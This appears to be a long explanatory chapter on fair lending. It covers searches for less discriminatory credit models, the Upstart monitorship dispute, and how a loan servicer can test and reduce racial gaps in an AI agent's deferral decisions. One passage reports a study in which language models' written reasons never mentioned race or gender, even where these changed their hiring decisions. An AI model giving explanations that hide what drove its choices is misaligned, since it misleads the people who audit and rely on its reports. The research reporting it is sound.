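*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) uses optimisation instead of random candidates. The method covers linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and approve applicants whose total is high enough. It looks for the model with the smallest gap that doesn't refuse a larger share of good applicants, or approve a larger share of bad ones, than the old model. If the search runs to completion, it either finds such a model or proves that no linear model qualifies on that data. It reached a provably best answer in 14 of 18 searches.

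In one search, the method reduced the gap in wrongful refusals between people with short and long credit records from 13.9 to 3.3 points. That improvement of 10.6 points shrank to 7.8 on data held back for testing. The method narrowed the gap on held-back data in 15 of the 18 searches. Accuracy held up less well, with at least one of the two error rates higher than the original model's in 16 of the 18. In one search on the German data, the share of bad applicants approved rose from 34% to 62%, although that test used only about 200 people.

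A company can always try one more model, so it needs a rule for stopping. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) recommend continuing while the expected reduction in the gap is worth more than the cost of training another model. They use the results so far to calculate a limit that the expected reduction is very unlikely to exceed. On public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. At that point it makes more sense to try a different type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) applies this approach to mortgage lending.

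Past data alone can't establish whether a candidate model is a real less discriminatory alternative. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the past applicants who repaid, and everyone in a second dataset that a court uses to measure the gap in approval rates between groups. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no gap on the second, but it is useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by how one can reasonably expect it to perform on future cases.

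### Upstart and its monitor

The best-documented dispute over accuracy involves Upstart, an online lending platform whose models use information such as where applicants went to college. In December 2020, Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. The last of the firm's four reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), explains why they never agreed on a standard for less discriminatory alternatives.

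The monitor found a significant approval gap for Black applicants. It varied the model's inputs and settings and identified an alternative that would reduce the gap. The monitor estimated a probable range for the current model's accuracy and presumed that any alternative with accuracy in that range would serve Upstart equally well. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly.

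Suppose, as a simplified example, that the current model is right about 8,000 of 10,000 borrowers and the alternative is right about 7,950. The current model's accuracy is 80%, give or take 0.8 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative's 79.5%. But if the models disagree about only 400 borrowers, with the current one right about 225 of them and the alternative about 175, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.5-point difference is 0.1 to 0.9 points. Upstart could then fairly conclude that the alternative is less accurate.

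Upstart's comparison is more precise because both models score the same borrowers. But the monitor's main point was that a difference can be statistically clear and still too small to affect the business. The monitor also warned that a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, since developers have already tuned the current model for accuracy. Upstart replied that its business depends on outside lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy.

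The monitor's range has its own weakness, because it depends on how much data the company has. With a million borrowers, it would shrink to 0.08 points either way, and the same alternative would fail even though it would cost no more per loan. The company can avoid this problem by setting a tolerance in advance, in money or missed payments. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists some tolerances that lenders use, including a loss of one or two percentage points, or any result that still beats an earlier version of the lender's system. Relman Colfax points out that a lender that tolerates a 5% decline before rebuilding a model will struggle to call a similar loss unacceptable when the purpose is to reduce discrimination.

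Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. But it updated its model before the monitor had finished analysing the alternative, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this recommendation. The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

### What a servicer can change in an agent

Hiding names and addresses stops the agent from reacting to them. Ordinary software can put the name back into the finished letter and tell the agent only which state's rules apply. But the borrower's message may still contain clues to race, and hiding names doesn't reduce a gap caused by missing proof of hardship. Hiding names can even widen a gap. In the earlier example, where the agent favoured distinctively Black surnames, hiding them would increase the gap from 12.8 points to 20.

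Changing the instructions is usually the cheapest option, and it works best when the new instruction addresses a known cause of the gap. Suppose the agent grants deferrals to 80% of borrowers who attach proof and 40% of those who don't, and 75% of white borrowers and 50% of Black borrowers attach it. A new instruction makes the agent ask the rest for a pay slip before deciding, and half of those asked in each group send one. The share with proof rises to 87.5% of white borrowers and 75% of Black borrowers. Deferral rates rise from 70% to 75% for white borrowers and from 60% to 70% for Black borrowers, so the gap falls from ten points to five. Because the extra exchange takes time, the servicer should count days late from the borrower's first message.

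A different language model may not react to the cue, but it may have a bias in the opposite direction. Priest, for example, found that rewriting complaints in one style removed one model's gap and reversed another's. The replacement model may also read Spanish less well or make more mistakes with the account software, so the auditor has to test every outcome again.

Software can insert the required disclosures as an approved paragraph that gives the cost of the deferral, the deadline and how to accept, so everyone who gets an offer receives the same facts. This doesn't affect who gets an offer. The paragraph may also contradict the rest of the letter, for instance by describing two deferred payments when the agent has offered one.

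The servicer can also have software decide eligibility instead of the model. The software would check the days late and past deferrals, and a written rule such as "expects full income within 90 days" would replace "temporary hardship". A surname cannot influence that calculation, but if the agent still has to read the borrower's letter to find when full income will resume, it may miss the date more often in some languages or dialects. The rule may also exclude people with irregular work who cannot name a date, which could be a disparate impact too. A written rule is still easier to examine and correct than a model's judgment.

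Staff who review the agent's decisions can correct obvious mistakes and approve unusual cases, but they can also add delays and biases of their own. In the Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest, officials alleged that the company had not properly overseen its models or the process for overriding them, according to the National Law Review. Reviewers should see a random sample of refusals as well as the cases the agent refers, because otherwise the agent's referrals determine who gets a second look.

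### Fairness instructions and changes inside the model

A general instruction to be fair is easy to add but may work only in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which job applicants to interview. They changed the names on real résumés to suggest a Black or a white man or woman, and tried four warnings against discrimination. With these warnings and a simple description of the task, the models showed almost no bias.

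The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. The warnings stayed the same, but interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

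Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the instructions also limited acceptances to the top 10% of applicants. The written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed.

Changes inside the models worked much better. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

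*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the activation, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *v* · *u* is the activation's position along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint. If texts about Black people average 3 along this direction and texts about white people average −1, the edit sets every activation's position to 1 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The edit applies at every layer of the model and to every word or part of a word.

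After the edit, gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced bias when résumés had no name but listed a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others.

Only someone with access to a model's internals can make this edit, so the study tested it on four open models. A servicer that rents a closed model would need the developer to make the edit. The study covered only hiring, two races and two genders, and did not test dialect. Its warning about instructions applies more directly to servicing, because a real agent reads staff notes, policies and account details that a simple test leaves out. The auditor should therefore test any fairness instruction in the complete system.

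### A search over five configurations

The auditor can first replay stored requests to see what each configuration would offer, and discard any configuration whose offers change with the borrower's name. Replays cannot show how borrowers would respond to a different offer, so the servicer also needs a trial with real requests. Suppose the servicer again knows each borrower's race and randomly assigns each of five configurations 4,000 new requests, half from white borrowers and half from Black borrowers.

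Before the trial, the servicer decides that an alternative may lower the repayment rate by at most 2 points and raise the complaint rate by at most 0.5 points. The repayment rate is the share of all borrowers who asked for help, including those refused, who are making their scheduled payments 90 days later. If it counted only borrowers with plans, a configuration could raise the rate by refusing risky borrowers.

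| Configuration | Plans offered to white borrowers | Plans offered to Black borrowers | Gap in points (±3) | Repayment rate (±1.5) | Complaint rate (about ±0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Current agent | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 62.0% | 2.1% |
| B. Names and addresses hidden | 69.6% | 61.5% | 8.1 | 62.3% | 2.0% |
| C. General fairness instruction | 68.9% | 62.0% | 6.9 | 61.8% | 2.2% |
| D. Asks everyone for proof | 74.1% | 69.3% | 4.8 | 61.5% | 2.4% |
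| E. Strict written rules | 57.0% | 53.5% | 3.5 | 58.0% | 2.9% |

Configuration E has the smallest gap but exceeds both limits. It also offers fewer plans to Black borrowers than the current agent does, so the smaller gap does not benefit them. Configuration D has the next smallest gap.

D's measured gap probably understates its true gap, because the servicer picked D for having a low figure. If all five configurations had a true gap of 8 points and a standard error of 1.5, the lowest of the five measured gaps would average about 6.3 points, and that configuration would look better than the others by chance alone. D might not be the best choice, since the 2.1-point difference between C and D is well within the margin of error.

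The servicer therefore runs A and D again on new borrowers, with 10,000 requests each:

| | A | D | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 9.6 | 6.2 | −3.4 (−6.0 to −0.8) |
| Repayment rate | 62.2% | 61.8% | −0.4 (−1.7 to 0.9) |
| Complaint rate | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.4) |

D reduces the gap by 3.4 points, compared with 5.2 points in the first trial. The intervals for repayment and complaints lie within the servicer's limits, so D qualifies. If the servicer had only race estimates with a correlation of 0.7, the interval for the gap would include zero, and the second trial would need about twice as many borrowers.

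The auditor should also check D's effect on other groups. Relman Colfax would not recommend an alternative that helped one group but created a significant gap for another. Asking for pay slips, for example, could hurt older borrowers who live on pensions. The auditor should compare accuracy as well as offer rates, because an agent might offer plans to two groups equally often but choose the wrong people more often in one of them. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) argues that fair-lending practice has neglected such differences in accuracy.

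### Is choosing by estimated race itself discrimination?

The servicer in this example chose D partly because of its effect on Black borrowers. Some lenders fear that choosing on this basis is disparate treatment. Several people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* worked at companies that keep race data away from the staff who build models. One company lets its developers run a tool that reports a model's bias. It limits the number of runs because someone who ran the tool 150 times could in effect fit the model to race.

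Black and colleagues reply that comparing the racial effects of whole models does not classify any individual by race, because every applicant faces the same model and nobody's result depends on their own race. They distinguish this from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected the use of race in decisions about individual college applicants. They accept that training a model to equalise approval rates may raise more legal concerns.

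Their argument came before the 2026 changes to Regulation B, which make the objection stronger. A critic could say that the servicer chose D to favour a group, which the rule forbids even when the criteria are neutral. The servicer's best answer is that D requires the same proof from every borrower, leads to better-informed decisions and raises the offer rate for both groups. The servicer could have adopted D without knowing anyone's race.

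In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a promotion exam because too few minority candidates had done well. But the Court said employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. By analogy, a servicer is on safer ground comparing configurations before adopting one than reversing decisions for particular borrowers because of their race. The objection is weakest when the agent reacts to names, since removing that reaction makes the agent treat people more alike.

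### Redress and retesting

Switching to D helps future borrowers but not those the old agent refused. The servicer can find many of them without estimating anyone's race by reviewing everyone who had the problem D corrects. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black borrowers asked the old agent for a deferral, and it refused 150 white and 300 Black borrowers who had attached no proof. If the servicer invites all 450 to send a pay slip, two-thirds of the invitations go to Black borrowers. Selecting borrowers by estimated race would miss many Black borrowers and treat individuals differently based on that estimate.

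If names affected the old agent's decisions, the servicer can rerun every refused request several times with names hidden and reopen those that are usually approved. A deferral may come too late for some of these borrowers. The servicer may then need to refund late fees, correct credit reports, or return or pay for a repossessed car.

The servicer should also retest after every change of model, prompt or policy. Upstart now tests for disparate impact before each model update. A policy change can matter as much as a new model. For example, if the servicer starts offering deferrals to borrowers up to 90 days late instead of 60, the agent will judge borrowers that no earlier test covered. Gillis and colleagues found that a change in the mix of customers can matter too. When they removed a tenth of the good borrowers from their search and test data, the reduction they could achieve in one search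 fell from 10.6 points to 4.4.

A fixed set of about 1,000 matched pairs may be enough to test a small change to the prompt. A new model or policy also requires a new comparison of real borrowers. The servicer should run the fixed set every month too, since a developer may update a rented model without notice. Some monthly tests will fail by chance, so the auditor should repeat any failed test on new files before anyone changes the agent.
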